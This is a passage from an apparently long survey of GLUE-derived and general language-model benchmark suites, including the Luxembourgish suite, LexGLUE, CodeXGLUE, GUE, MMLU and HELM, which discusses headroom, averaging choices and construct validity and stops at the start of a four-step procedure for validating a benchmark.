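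Low human scores on CLUE's news-title task are probably due more to the labels than to the readers. A title can belong to both finance and technology, but CLUE accepts only one category. Most of CLUE's real headroom was in other tasks, such as multiple-choice reading, where people scored 96.0 and the best model scored 73.3.

The Russian suite also had plenty of headroom in May 2021, when people scored well above the best model. In 2023, Declerck and colleagues found that people still led on every task in XTREME, the multilingual suite, and were eight points ahead of the best system overall. The researchers left out XGLUE because it has no human score.

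### Large language models on the newest suites

The Luxembourgish suite, released in April 2026, has no human score either. Plum and colleagues tested six encoders, fine-tuned on each task, and four large language models, given only a prompt describing the task. The table compares the strongest of each kind by F1 score. mmBERT is a multilingual encoder.

| Task | mmBERT, fine-tuned | GPT-5-mini, prompted |
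|---|---|---|
| Matching headlines to articles | 85.6 | 88.9 |
| Sentiment | 53.4 | 56.4 |
| Acceptable or not | 90.0 | 75.2 |
| Type of grammatical error | 88.8 | 51.5 |
| Named entities | 90.4 | 67.2 |
| News topics | 98.9 | 89.3 |
| Voice-assistant commands | 78.3 | 38.3 |
| Entailment | 52.8 | 88.5 |
| Plain average | 79.8 | 69.4 |

Plum and colleagues do not report averages, but averaging their results puts a small encoder ten points ahead of a much larger general model.

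Much like Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers, GPT-5-mini got instructions, while the encoders got thousands of labelled examples and could learn each dataset's conventions. In the grammar task, for instance, the artificial errors include randomly deleted words and rare spellings from a spellchecker's records. An encoder can learn to recognise those patterns, but a prompted model has to guess them. The voice-assistant test has only 66 items, so each answer changes accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

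The gap between the two models is therefore weak evidence that Luxembourgish is still hard for large language models. GPT-5-mini is also the smaller version of a 2025 model, and much stronger models have come out since. Its high entailment score may be partly due to memorised test items.

The news topic task had almost no headroom at release. All six encoders scored between 97.2 and 99.0, so the task is of little use for comparing them. On the sentiment task, the best encoder scored 58.7, but the two native speakers who labelled the data often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without a human score, it is hard to know whether 58.7 is a poor result or close to the best possible.

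Altinok's Turkish suite makes headroom hard to measure for a different reason. For several tasks, a small classifier and a large language model, Snowflake Arctic, each proposed labels. People reviewed the items on which the two disagreed and only spot-checked the rest. If both models make the same mistake, it can become the official answer, and a later model that makes the same mistakes as Arctic could then outscore careful human readers. The grammar task has stronger safeguards. Four people judged each sentence and at least three had to agree, which is close to Bowman and Dahl's suggestion of dropping disputed items.

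### Was headroom a goal?

CLUE was designed to leave models room to improve. Xu and colleagues looked for difficult but solvable tasks and used a small model to filter easy items out of the news and app datasets. They expected the gap between models and people to encourage better models, and planned to add new tasks or new kinds of evaluation once it closed.

The recent suites have priorities other than difficulty. Altinok lists six contributions, including a standard Turkish benchmark, evaluation scripts and tests of existing models, but none concerns difficulty for current systems. Šuppa and colleagues wanted a thorough assessment of Slovak models and a public leaderboard. Plum and colleagues wanted to find out how well existing models handle Luxembourgish, and call the release a foundation for further work. The Sinhala team dropped two nearly solved tasks, but mainly because the articles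 revealed the answers.

This is a reasonable choice for languages with no shared test. A developer choosing between two Luxembourgish encoders can learn a lot from the grammar and voice-assistant tasks, even though the news-topic task is nearly solved. The lack of headroom matters more when researchers use a suite to track progress over several years, as they did with GLUE.

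## Single-domain suites that kept the name and general suites that dropped it

Wang and colleagues left medical notes and scientific papers out of SuperGLUE because they wanted tasks that ordinary college-educated people could do. Also in 2019, three researchers at the US National Institutes of Health built a suite modeled on GLUE, largely from those two kinds of text, and named it BLUE. Other teams used names based on GLUE for suites covering law, program code, conversation, proteins and DNA. MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM, probably the best-known tests of general ability since SuperGLUE, have names that aren't based on GLUE.

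### Medicine and law

Several groups had pretrained models on medical or scientific text by 2019, but they tested them on different datasets, or on slightly different versions of the same one. *Transfer Learning in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Peng, Yan and Lu, 2019) introduced BLUE (Biomedical Language Understanding Evaluation) to allow a fair comparison. BLUE gathers ten existing datasets under five tasks. For example, a system marks the names of diseases and chemicals, or works out how two drugs interact. Four of the datasets use clinical text. One of them, MedNLI, is an inference task labelled by two radiologists.

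BLUE keeps GLUE's unweighted mean but has no private labels or diagnostic set. Peng and colleagues expected models that did well on most of BLUE to handle other biomedical tasks better, which is GLUE's aim limited to one field. They did not test this expectation on tasks outside the suite.

The mean has the same weakness as GLUE's. The best model, a BERT trained further on research abstracts and hospital notes, scored 82.3, and a larger version with the same training scored 79.2. More than half of that gap comes from a sentence-similarity dataset with 20 test pairs, on which the smaller model scored 91.6 and the larger one 75.1. Peng and colleagues noticed that results on this dataset were unstable, and picked the best of several runs on the development data. (Their total for ELMo is also wrong. They give 78.8, but its ten scores average 74.8.)

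LexGLUE, a benchmark for law, took most of its selection criteria from SuperGLUE but reversed one by favoring datasets that require legal expertise (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021). In two of its seven tasks, a system reads the facts of a case at the European Court of Human Rights and predicts which articles of the human rights convention the state violated, or allegedly violated. In others it sorts US Supreme Court opinions into 14 issue areas or finds unfair clauses in the terms of service of companies such as YouTube and eBay. Most of the datasets put older documents in the training set and newer ones in the test set. The Supreme Court training cases end in 1982 and the test cases begin in 1991, so a model has to handle changes in the law and its language.

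Chalkidis and colleagues state the same main aim for LexGLUE as GLUE had. They wanted to encourage generic models that can do many legal tasks, possibly with little training on each. But they excluded very small datasets, such as those with fewer than 5,000 documents, because simple models do badly on them and small test sets give unreliable results. These are sound reasons, but GLUE used small datasets to reward systems that bring knowledge from elsewhere. LexGLUE's smallest training set has 5,000 examples, compared with 634 in GLUE.

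On the Supreme Court task, a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, with no pretraining, got a micro-F1 (F1 pooled over all the labels) of 74.0. The five general-purpose pretrained models got between 68.3 and 72.9, and only the two models pretrained on legal text beat the classifier, at 76.4 and 76.6. GLUE's designers had expected separate models without pretraining to become uncompetitive, but this one was still competitive on this task. When the same classifier had to choose the right summary of a court ruling from five options, it got 22.4%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

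LexGLUE reports an arithmetic, a harmonic and a geometric mean, following Shavrina and Malykh, and Legal-BERT comes first on all three. The benchmark's labels are public, and it has no diagnostic set. It also has no human score, because paying several lawyers to redo the labels would cost too much. Cost also limited *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon* (2023), which used at most 1,000 test items per dataset on a budget of up to $50. It tested ChatGPT with prompts alone, without training it on the tasks, and concluded that it had "a Long Way to Go". That model is now more than three years old, so the result is no guide to current systems.

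### Code and conversation

*CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites GLUE and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, as evidence that a varied benchmark speeds up research. The suite has ten tasks and 14 datasets for software development. The tasks include finding security flaws in C functions, picking the Python function that matches a description, fixing bugs and translating Java into C#.

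Six of the ten tasks require generating text or code, so CodeXGLUE tests writing at least as much as understanding. Lu and colleagues score some of this output with BLEU, one of the word-overlap metrics that Wang and colleagues distrusted. One task, translating software documentation between English and four other languages, does not involve code.

CodeXGLUE averages scores within each task but doesn't combine its ten tasks into one score. In clone detection (recognising programs that do the same thing), the baseline CodeBERT scored 96.5 on one dataset and 84.3 on the other, for an overall 90.4. Teams email their predictions to Microsoft, which withholds the test answers. Microsoft discourages groups from sending many submissions in a short time but sets no daily limit. Eight of the datasets are older than the suite, so some answers were probably already public, as with GLUE.

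Lu and colleagues also built a check for shortcuts into code search, one of the main tests. A model can often match a description to a function by the function's name alone, so they replaced the names of functions and variables with neutral ones such as "func" and "arg0". The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right function always comes first in the results and 0.5 if it always comes second. With the new names, CodeBERT's score fell from 0.869 to 0.507 and RoBERTa's from 0.809 to 0.419. In the final test, the model also has to search all 19,210 test functions instead of 1,000, and CodeBERT scores 0.272. GLUE kept its hand-made examples out of the main score, whereas in CodeXGLUE a model that relies on names scores lower on the task itself.

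Pretraining helped more on some tasks than others. On the security task, CodeBERT was 62.1% accurate, compared with 60.7% for a small convolutional network without pretraining, which looks for short local patterns. These baselines date from 2021 and have about 125 million parameters, so they are only of historical interest.

DialoGLUE (Dialogue Language Understanding Evaluation) appeared in September 2020 and covers conversations in which a person wants something done, such as a bank query or a restaurant booking. It combines seven existing datasets and four kinds of task. The tasks are to identify the customer's intention, mark the details of a booking, turn a request into a tree of nested instructions, and keep track of what the customer wants over several turns.

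Of the single-domain suites here, DialoGLUE stays closest to GLUE's purpose. Its stated goals are transfer between tasks, adaptation to new domains and learning from few examples. One leaderboard track allows only about 10% of the training data. In that track, teams train five models for each task and the leaderboard reports the average of the five runs, which reduces the effect of luck. The suite averages its seven task scores. Teams upload predictions to a server, but the test files come from datasets that others had already published, so the answers were probably never secret. DialoGLUE has no separate diagnostic set.

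After pretraining on a large collection of open-ended conversations and further training on the suite's own text, the baseline models improved on the best earlier results for five of the seven datasets. The suite seems to have little active support now. Amazon still hosts the trained baselines but marks them "Not currently being updated".

### Proteins and DNA

Researchers write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in the chain, so models built for text can pretrain on proteins by filling in missing letters. In *ProteinGLUE multi-task benchmark suite for self-supervised protein modeling*, Capel, Weiler and colleagues (2022) complained that most such models were then tested on only one or two other tasks, too few to show how widely useful they were. They believed that language models would have developed much more slowly without varied suites like GLUE.

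ProteinGLUE has seven tasks, each requiring a prediction for every amino acid, such as whether it is buried inside the folded protein or whether an antibody would bind there. Capel and colleagues left out tasks with one label per protein because a reliable test would need about 10,000 proteins. By their count, even 56 test proteins give plenty of labels for the antibody task. But neighbouring amino acids are not independent, so that test is effectively smaller than the number of labels suggests.

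Some of the training sets differ in size as much as GLUE's do, with 8,803 proteins for each of four tasks and 179 for the antibody task. Pretraining improved results on several tasks, though a model with 110 million parameters did no better than one with 42 million. Each task keeps its own metric, and the suite has no average score, private test data or diagnostic set. *Large-scale multi-omic biosequence transformers for modeling protein–nucleic acid interactions*, which introduces a joint model of proteins and DNA, uses the suite to test predictions about single amino acids.

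*DNABERT-2* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2023) introduced a DNA suite called GUE (Genome Understanding Evaluation). It contains 28 datasets in seven tasks, with sequences of 70 to 1,000 letters from humans, mice, yeast and the Covid virus. The tasks include finding promoters, the stretches of DNA where the cell starts to read a gene. An extension, GUE+, adds eight datasets of longer sequences.

Zhou and colleagues paid more attention to headroom than most. On one older dataset, every version of a rival model had scored between 97% and 98%. They kept datasets on which most existing models had middling scores, such as an F1 between 0.3 and 0.8, and could be told apart. They reworked the others by balancing the classes, adding misleading examples or cutting the training data, then retested the models. This tuned the suite to the weaknesses of 2023's models, much as SuperGLUE was tuned to BERT's.

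Which model leads on GUE also depends on an arbitrary choice of how to average the scores. Zhou and colleagues average over the 28 datasets, ten of which concern chemical marks on the proteins that package yeast DNA. On that average, a version of DNABERT-2 with extra pretraining on GUE's own training sequences comes first with 67.8, and the far larger Nucleotide Transformer gets 66.9. If each of the seven tasks counts equally, as in GLUE, Nucleotide Transformer leads by 72.9 to 72.3.

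Researchers still use GUE. *SPACE* (2025) tests a new DNA model on it, and *DNA Language Models* (Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey, 2026) uses it to find out how much pretraining contributes. The latter compares DNABERT-2, which has 117 million parameters, with ConvNova, a convolutional network with at most 27 million. The scores are Matthews correlations multiplied by 100.

| Datasets | DNABERT-2, pretrained | DNABERT-2, no pretraining | ConvNova, no pretraining |
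|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast chemical marks (10) | 56.0 | 42.3 | 55.0 |
| Promoters, human (6) | 77.4 | 54.3 | 74.1 |
| Protein binding sites, human (5) | 70.1 | 32.9 | 47.2 |
| Protein binding sites, mouse (5) | 68.4 | 50.2 | 66.3 |
| Splice sites, human (1) | 85.0 | 55.5 | 86.4 |
| Covid variants (1) | 71.0 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| All 28 | 66.9 | 46.0 | 61.3 |

Pretraining adds almost 21 points to DNABERT-2's score but does not help ConvNova, which scored 61.1 with it and 61.3 without. Nearly three quarters of DNABERT-2's remaining lead over ConvNova comes from the five datasets on human binding sites. On the other 23, ConvNova, a small network, does nearly as well when trained on each dataset from scratch.

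Several of the pretrained DNABERT-2 figures match those of Zhou and colleagues to two decimal places, so they are probably the published scores and not new runs, and the training settings may differ. *BEND* (2023) points out that the first GUE results included no baselines other than language models. Those results therefore could not have shown how well small networks do.

### What the letters stand for

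Most of these teams explain the name by pointing to GLUE's success. Peng and colleagues credit GLUE with promoting general-purpose language models and wanted to do the same for biomedicine. Chalkidis and colleagues cite its widespread use, and Lu and colleagues cite its effect on research. Zhou and colleagues present GUE without mentioning GLUE, although the names are similar.

The full names behind these acronyms fit awkwardly. LexGLUE stands for Legal General Language Understanding Evaluation, so "general" means general within law. Chalkidis and colleagues concede in a footnote that "understanding" is debatable, and they use it in the field's customary sense, for systems that analyse text instead of producing it. Microsoft expands CodeXGLUE as the General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark for code, though the suite is mostly about writing. ProteinGLUE stands for "Protein General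 Language (of life) representation Evaluation", which has no word beginning with U.

Some of the shorter acronyms now refer to two unrelated benchmarks. FLUE is the name of both a French suite and a financial English suite. CLUE is the name of the Chinese suite and, since 2022, also of a set of clinical tasks based on hospital records.

### MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in the same month as DialoGLUE. They noted that models had quickly caught up with people on GLUE and SuperGLUE, and argued that both suites tested linguistic skills more than overall understanding. MMLU instead has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law and medicine.

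A model does no training on MMLU's tasks. Its prompt contains at most five solved questions from the subject, followed by the one to answer. This goes further than GLUE, because one unchanged model has to answer everything with what it already knows. In 2020, GPT-3 got 43.9% right, compared with 25% for guessing, which left plenty of room for improvement. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. By 2025 the leading models were close to 90%, and many developers had moved on to MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten answer options.

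MMLU most obviously resembles GLUE in reporting an average accuracy. It weights all questions equally, so subjects with more questions count for more, whereas GLUE weights all tasks equally. MMLU's answers are public.

BIG-bench (Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, 2022) made an open call for tasks, as SuperGLUE had, but on a much larger scale. More than 400 people from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks, and reviewers discussed the submissions in public. The organisers cited SuperGLUE as an example of how quickly benchmarks become too easy, so they asked for tasks they believed were beyond current models. The tasks include chess positions, logic puzzles and guessing a film from a row of emoji.

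Each BIG-bench task has a preferred metric, which the organisers rescale so that 0 means poor performance and 100 very good performance before they average the results. This partly solves the problem of combining scores in different units. The answers are public, but the files contain an unusual string of characters so that developers can find and remove them from training text. Researchers at Google later picked out 23 tasks on which models still scored below people, and in February 2025 they replaced each with a harder one to make BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The best general-purpose model at the time scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%, both calculated as harmonic means, which Shavrina and Malykh had suggested for GLUE.

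HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which a Stanford group released in 2022, departs furthest from GLUE's format. The HELM paper cites SuperGLUE and BIG-bench as examples of collections that take each dataset as it comes, usually with accuracy as the only metric. The Stanford group first listed the uses and qualities it wanted to measure, then looked for datasets. HELM tests models on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising news, and wherever possible measures accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxic language and efficiency in each.

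HELM reuses SuperGLUE's BoolQ questions and parts of MMLU. It also has 26 specialised scenarios, including pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, which serve much the same purpose as GLUE's diagnostic set. HELM gives all models the same prompts. Comparing models under the same conditions was also one of the reasons for creating GLUE and most of the suites named after it. Before HELM, developers had tested the 30 models it covers on an average of 18% of the core scenarios, and the Stanford group raised that to 96%.

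### The six features in both groups

| Suite | Established datasets | Reward for shared knowledge | Single score | Private labels | Diagnostic set | Beyond current systems at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLUE | All | Some small datasets | Plain mean | No | No | Not a criterion |
| LexGLUE | Nearly all | Weak, as it excludes small datasets | Three kinds of mean | No | No | Yes |
| CodeXGLUE | Eight, plus new ones | Weak, as most datasets are large | Within tasks only | Yes | No | Not a criterion |
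| DialoGLUE | All | Track with 10% of the data | Plain mean | Server, but older public data | No | Not a criterion |
| ProteinGLUE | All | Some small datasets | None | No | No | Mixed |
| GUE | Reworked | Strong for one type of model | Mean over datasets | No | No | Yes |
| MMLU | New collection | One model, no task training | Mean accuracy | No | No | Yes |
| BIG-bench | New tasks | One model, no task training | Mean of rescaled scores | No | No | Yes |
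| HELM | Mostly | One model, same prompts | Win rate for each metric | No | Specialised scenarios | Not a criterion |

The general suites clearly put more emphasis on knowledge shared across tasks, the feature closest to GLUE's purpose, than the single-domain suites do. MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM were designed for a single model that does every task, while the single-domain suites let a team fine-tune a separate copy for each dataset. On some single-domain tasks, a model with no pretraining does about as well as a pretrained one. The suites that share GLUE's name resemble it more in how they obtained their tasks, since nearly all of their builders collected datasets that specialists already used.

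A suite's name is still a poor guide to whether it gave up GLUE's aim. Chalkidis and colleagues repeat that aim almost word for word for law, and DialoGLUE's few-example track rewards transfer more directly than GLUE did. SuperGLUE and XGLUE kept both the name and the aim. The nine suites in the table are a selection of well-known cases, so counting them cannot show how often a suite keeps only one of the two.

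Part of the difference comes from a change in method rather than aims. In 2018, a model needed training on a task's examples before it could do the task. From GPT-3 onwards, a prompt was often enough, so a suite could test one unchanged model on dozens of subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues designed their test around prompting, but the builders of DialoGLUE, working at the same time, did not. A year later, LexGLUE's builders still planned for fine-tuning, which made sense for the legal models that researchers could then download and train.

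Both groups also include suites that test specialist knowledge. MMLU has questions on professional medicine and law, so it shares some subjects with BLUE and LexGLUE. SuperGLUE excluded specialist subjects, but MMLU covers many of them, and hardly anyone could answer the questions in all 57 of its subjects.

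## Whether a high average shows general understanding

On SuperGLUE, a combination of DeBERTa models scored 90.3 and T5 scored 88.9. People have used results like these to support three different claims.

- Comparison: DeBERTa does better than T5 on these eight tasks.
- Forecast: DeBERTa will also do better than T5 on language tasks that nobody has tried yet.
- Understanding: DeBERTa understands English.

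The leaderboard directly supports the claim that one model does better than another on GLUE's tasks, as long as the test is large enough and the labels are right. Predicting that the model will do well elsewhere requires evidence from other tasks. Claiming that it understands language also requires a definition of understanding, because otherwise nobody can say which scores would count for or against the claim. GLUE's name contains both "general" and "understanding", so readers easily move from the first claim to the other two.

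### The case against the stronger claims

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and three colleagues made the best-known case against reading GLUE this way in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum of everything in the world, where the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues think researchers likewise mistake a limited collection for a complete one when they treat GLUE, or the image dataset ImageNet, as a measure of general ability. They call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

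They object first to how GLUE's designers chose the tasks. They argue that a test of general understanding should start from a theory of the abilities involved, but that GLUE seems to have been put together from whatever tasks were available. In their view, it leaves out pragmatics (how people mean more than their words literally say) and the proper handling of negation.

Raji and colleagues get some details of GLUE wrong. They write that its designers picked the tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues, but the roughly 30 proposals were for SuperGLUE and came from a public call. For GLUE, Wang and colleagues reported only that they used existing datasets because the field had "implicitly agreed upon" them as challenging and interesting. Raji and colleagues also count two similarity and paraphrase tasks where GLUE has three (MRPC, STS-B and QQP), so they list eight tasks instead of nine.

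The miscount doesn't matter, but the mix-up over the proposals matters slightly. It makes the objection to GLUE stronger, because GLUE's actual reason for choosing its datasets has even less to do with a theory of language than a call for proposals would. The objection to SuperGLUE is weaker, since its designers had six written criteria and tested the candidate tasks on people. The complaint about negation is a fair criticism of GLUE's average score but not of the whole benchmark, because the diagnostic set has tags for negation and double negation.

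Raji and colleagues also object that GLUE and SuperGLUE mix knowledge of language with knowledge of the world. Someone who knows how "unless" works can use that knowledge in a text about tax or football, but facts about the world are unlimited, and no test can cover them all. A system that gets the COPA question about a shadow on the grass wrong may have misread the sentence or may lack the fact that sunlight makes shadows, and the score is the same either way.

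Background knowledge can even lead a system to the wrong answer. One RTE text in SuperGLUE reports the death of Dana Reeve, "the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve", and the system must decide whether the text entails "Christopher Reeve had an accident". Reeve did have a famous riding accident, but the text doesn't mention it, so the correct label is "not entailment".

Their last argument is that no finite dataset can be general. GLUE's text is all English, mostly a particular kind of American English, and adding more tasks would not make the benchmark general. They would use benchmarks only for narrow, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors or removing one of its parts to see what that part contributed.

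A finite set of tasks could still support a general conclusion, though. An opinion poll is finite too, and it can tell us about a whole country because the pollsters know which population they sampled. GLUE's nine tasks couldn't have been sampled that way, because nobody has a list of all language tasks. The important objection is therefore that the tasks were chosen for convenience, and it counts against the forecast as well as the claim about understanding. Raji and colleagues do accept that a suite like GLUE can show whether a system generalises across the tasks it includes.

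Bender and Alexander Koller had already raised a more basic problem in 2020. According to Raji and colleagues, the two argued that linguistic form alone does not give meaning, and that researchers tend to misread some benchmarks as showing that a system grasps meaning when it may only be handling that form well enough to pass. Raji and colleagues add that understanding also draws on physical and social experience and on a sense of what the other speaker has in mind, which text-only tasks cannot fully test.

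If this argument is right, no GLUE score, however high, could show understanding. But the argument doesn't count against the forecast, since a system that was extremely good at handling form might also do well on every new text task. It also applies less directly to the leading models of 2026, which take in images as well as text.

Bowman and Dahl set a standard that a benchmark could actually fail or meet. If one system clearly beats another on a benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. They list three minimum conditions:

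- The test examples cover the full range of words and constructions that people use in that kind of text.
- There is a plausible way in which the examples test every language skill the task calls for.
- A system cannot get near the human score by any other route.

MNLI fails the last of these, as the experiments with hypothesis-only classifiers and HANS showed. If a benchmark met that standard, a clear gain on it should come with a similar gain on any other reasonable test of the same task in the same kind of text.

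Bowman and Dahl know of no general way to prove that a high score on a benchmark shows skill at the task it tests, and they find problems with each usual source of data. Questions that users put to a real product depend on what they thought it could do. Experts tend to write about the phenomena that experts study. Crowdworkers write many easy, repetitive examples. If researchers keep only the examples that fool an existing model, they may leave out skills that the task needs but that the model already has.

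Even a benchmark that passed would only help predict a model's performance on one task in one variety of language. The average of nine such benchmarks would still be weak evidence of how the model would do on a tenth task.

### What the designers claimed, and what happened next

GLUE's designers made more careful claims about it than many of their readers did. Wang and colleagues described GLUE as rewarding good performance on a "circumscribed set of tasks". The SuperGLUE paper, also by Wang and colleagues, offered a measure of "progress toward" general-purpose language understanding technology for English. Raji and colleagues quote Microsoft's phrase "milestone toward general AI", about DeBERTa, as an example of how companies use such scores in marketing.

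SuperGLUE selects tasks for difficulty and variety rather than from a list of language skills. The field has no standard list, and most tasks need several skills at once, so a low score would not show which one was missing. SuperGLUE also treats some overlap between tasks as desirable, because a system should show the same broad ability when the wording and setting change. Some tasks do have a clear target, such as cause and effect in COPA and word senses in WiC.

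This answers the suggestion that they just took whatever was available. It also means accepting the critics' main point, because without a list of skills nobody can show that a suite covers them.

The better reply is that pretraining, the method that led on GLUE in 2018, went on to do well elsewhere. The GPT and BERT papers both used GLUE to showcase their results, and Wang and colleagues noted in 2019 that pretraining had also worked for question answering and parsing. Researchers have since used pretraining for Chinese, Luxembourgish and DNA.

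That is evidence for a forecast about methods, but it is weaker evidence about individual systems, because a high rank on GLUE did not always carry over to other tests. ELECTRA, for example, dropped on AdvGLUE. The record is also a single success chosen in hindsight, and pretraining might have become dominant without GLUE.

### Kinds of validity

The critics and the designers argued mostly from examples. Psychologists had faced the same problem long before, because nobody can measure a trait such as openness to experience directly. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity for psychological tests. The table lists the kinds of construct validity that researchers usually distinguish, with examples from GLUE and related benchmarks.

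| Kind of validity | What a builder should check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks like a test of the ability | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another looks like a test of understanding |
| Content | The test covers every important part of the ability | GLUE has no long documents and no writing |
| Ecological | The test resembles real use | BoolQ's questions came from Google users, but hardly anyone needs WNLI's sentence pairs |
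| Predictive | The score forecasts later performance | Peng and colleagues expected this of BLUE but did not test it |
| Criterion | The score matches an outside measure of success | A good BoolQ score should mean satisfied users |
| Convergent | The test agrees with other tests of the same ability | RTE ranks systems differently from most of GLUE's other inference tasks, which counts against it |
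| Discriminant | The test differs from tests of other abilities | CoLA, on grammar, should not rank systems exactly as a sentiment task does |

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how many benchmark builders make such checks. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. A language model screened these down to 522. Then 29 specialists read the 522 papers, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

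About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Around 12% took their test items only from data that was easy to get, and another 27% did so in part, so Raji and colleagues' complaint about convenience applies to roughly two papers in five. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of something similar.

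Only 16.0% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the other papers, readers have no direct way to tell a real difference from luck.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The search would also have missed GLUE and SuperGLUE, because neither abstract contains "LLM" or "language model", so the results describe the benchmarks that came after them.

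Bean and colleagues examined one benchmark in detail: GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They judged it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but wanted more clarity when people use the results as evidence of logical reasoning. A similar judgment would probably apply to most of GLUE's tasks.

They also have a practical way to handle tests that mix language and world knowledge. A benchmark builder can test the background facts separately and adjust the score, so that a system doesn't lose marks for reading comprehension because it lacked a fact. For the COPA question, the builder would first ask the system what sunlight does.

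### Tests that should agree and tests that should not

Convergent and discriminant validity are the two kinds of validity that researchers can check using only scores. Suppose a team has four tests: negation in news, negation in fiction, pronouns in news, and pronouns in fiction. The team runs many models on all four and calculates how closely the scores on each pair of tests correlate. The table shows three invented results.

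| Pair of tests | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same skill, different text (negation in news, negation in fiction) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Different skill, same text (negation in news, pronouns in news) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Different skill, different text (negation in news, pronouns in fiction) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In result A, scores on the two negation tests correlate with each other but not with scores on the pronoun tests, so the negation tests have convergent and discriminant validity. In result C, scores group by the kind of text, and the "negation" test mostly measures the ability to read news.

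In result B, the most interesting of the three for GLUE, scores on the negation tests correlate with each other, but they correlate just as well with scores on the pronoun tests, so there is no sign that the negation tests measure negation in particular. All four tests might be measuring the model's size. Result B is still the best of the three for forecasting, because a model's score on any one test predicts its scores on the others.

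Scores that rise together across different tests support the forecast but don't show what the tests measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis that went online in February 2026, Kearns (2025) examined 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and found that scores do rise together, with an average correlation between tasks of 0.64. Correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.11, between judging sentences about sport and a puzzle about liars, to 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking up details in a list.

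Some of this agreement comes from model size. If size correlates at 0.7 with each of two tests that otherwise have nothing in common, the tests will correlate with each other at about 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7). Kearns estimated how well each model should do given its number of parameters, subtracted that from its scores and compared what was left. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so among models of the same size, those that do better on one task still tend to do better on others.

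Kearns then used factor analysis, which tries to explain many scores by a few hidden abilities. In a standard version, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. An earlier study of 591 models had found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns thinks this factor mostly reflects model size. His preferred analysis includes size explicitly and rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%. It produces three sizeable factors, which explain 41%, 36% and 14%.

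His own results do not quite support that explanation. When he rescaled the scores but left size out, he got almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling broke up the single factor, so whether models appear to have one general ability depends partly on the scale of the scores.

Kearns also tested the forecast directly. He held out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and fitted the link to the held-out task on the weakest 80% of its scores. He then predicted the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be chance (p = 0.64), so this does not show that his model forecasts better than the earlier one. Both did much better than size, which is decent evidence that results on some tasks forecast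 results on others, at least when all the tasks are multiple-choice and from one collection.

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (September 2026), Paquin and Jain asked whether MMLU's overall score measures a single ability. They applied item response theory to 1,000 open models' answers to MMLU's 14,042 questions and estimated two abilities for each model, one for science and maths subjects and one for everything else. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, but allowing for both predicted held-out answers better than assuming one, so Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU does not measure a single ability.

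They are statistically right, but 0.965 is very close to 1. For 83.5% of the models, the two abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation. The exceptions included models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, which did much better on science and maths.

Their stronger claim, that MMLU's score mainly reflects recall of facts rather than reasoning, has less evidence. They divided the questions into science and maths and all other subjects, which doesn't cleanly separate reasoning from recall, since college biology needs a lot of recall and formal logic falls in the non-science group. They also measured nine features of each question's text, such as how deeply its logic is nested, and these explained under 4% of the variation in difficulty. Only the number of named people, places or things clearly affected the two groups differently. Higher numbers made science and maths questions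 harder and made no difference to the others.

Someone who needs a model for science and picks the top 50 by overall score would miss 22% of the top 50 by science score. When Paquin and Jain used random groups of whole subjects of the same size instead of science, the figure was 22.4%, and with random questions it was 14.4%. Any short test reorders the top 50 to some extent, and they say the 22% is not independent evidence of separate abilities. The overall score forecasts science results about as well as it forecasts results on any other group of subjects that size, though someone choosing a model for science should still look at the science score.

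### Saying in advance what understanding predicts

Correlations cannot identify what the shared ability is. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that before building a test, researchers need to commit to a nomological network, which is a map of how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. Cronbach and Meehl proposed the idea in 1955.

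Freiesleben prefers this account of validity to two later ones. On the causal account, a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores, which is hard to show for a language model. The other account focuses on whether people's uses and interpretations of a score have enough support, and Freiesleben thinks it gives too little help in working out what the ability is.

His procedure has four steps, which he illustrates with reasoning:

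1. Draw the network. Reasoning consists of tasks such as continuing a number sequence, should go with working memory, and should be independent of emotional intelligence.
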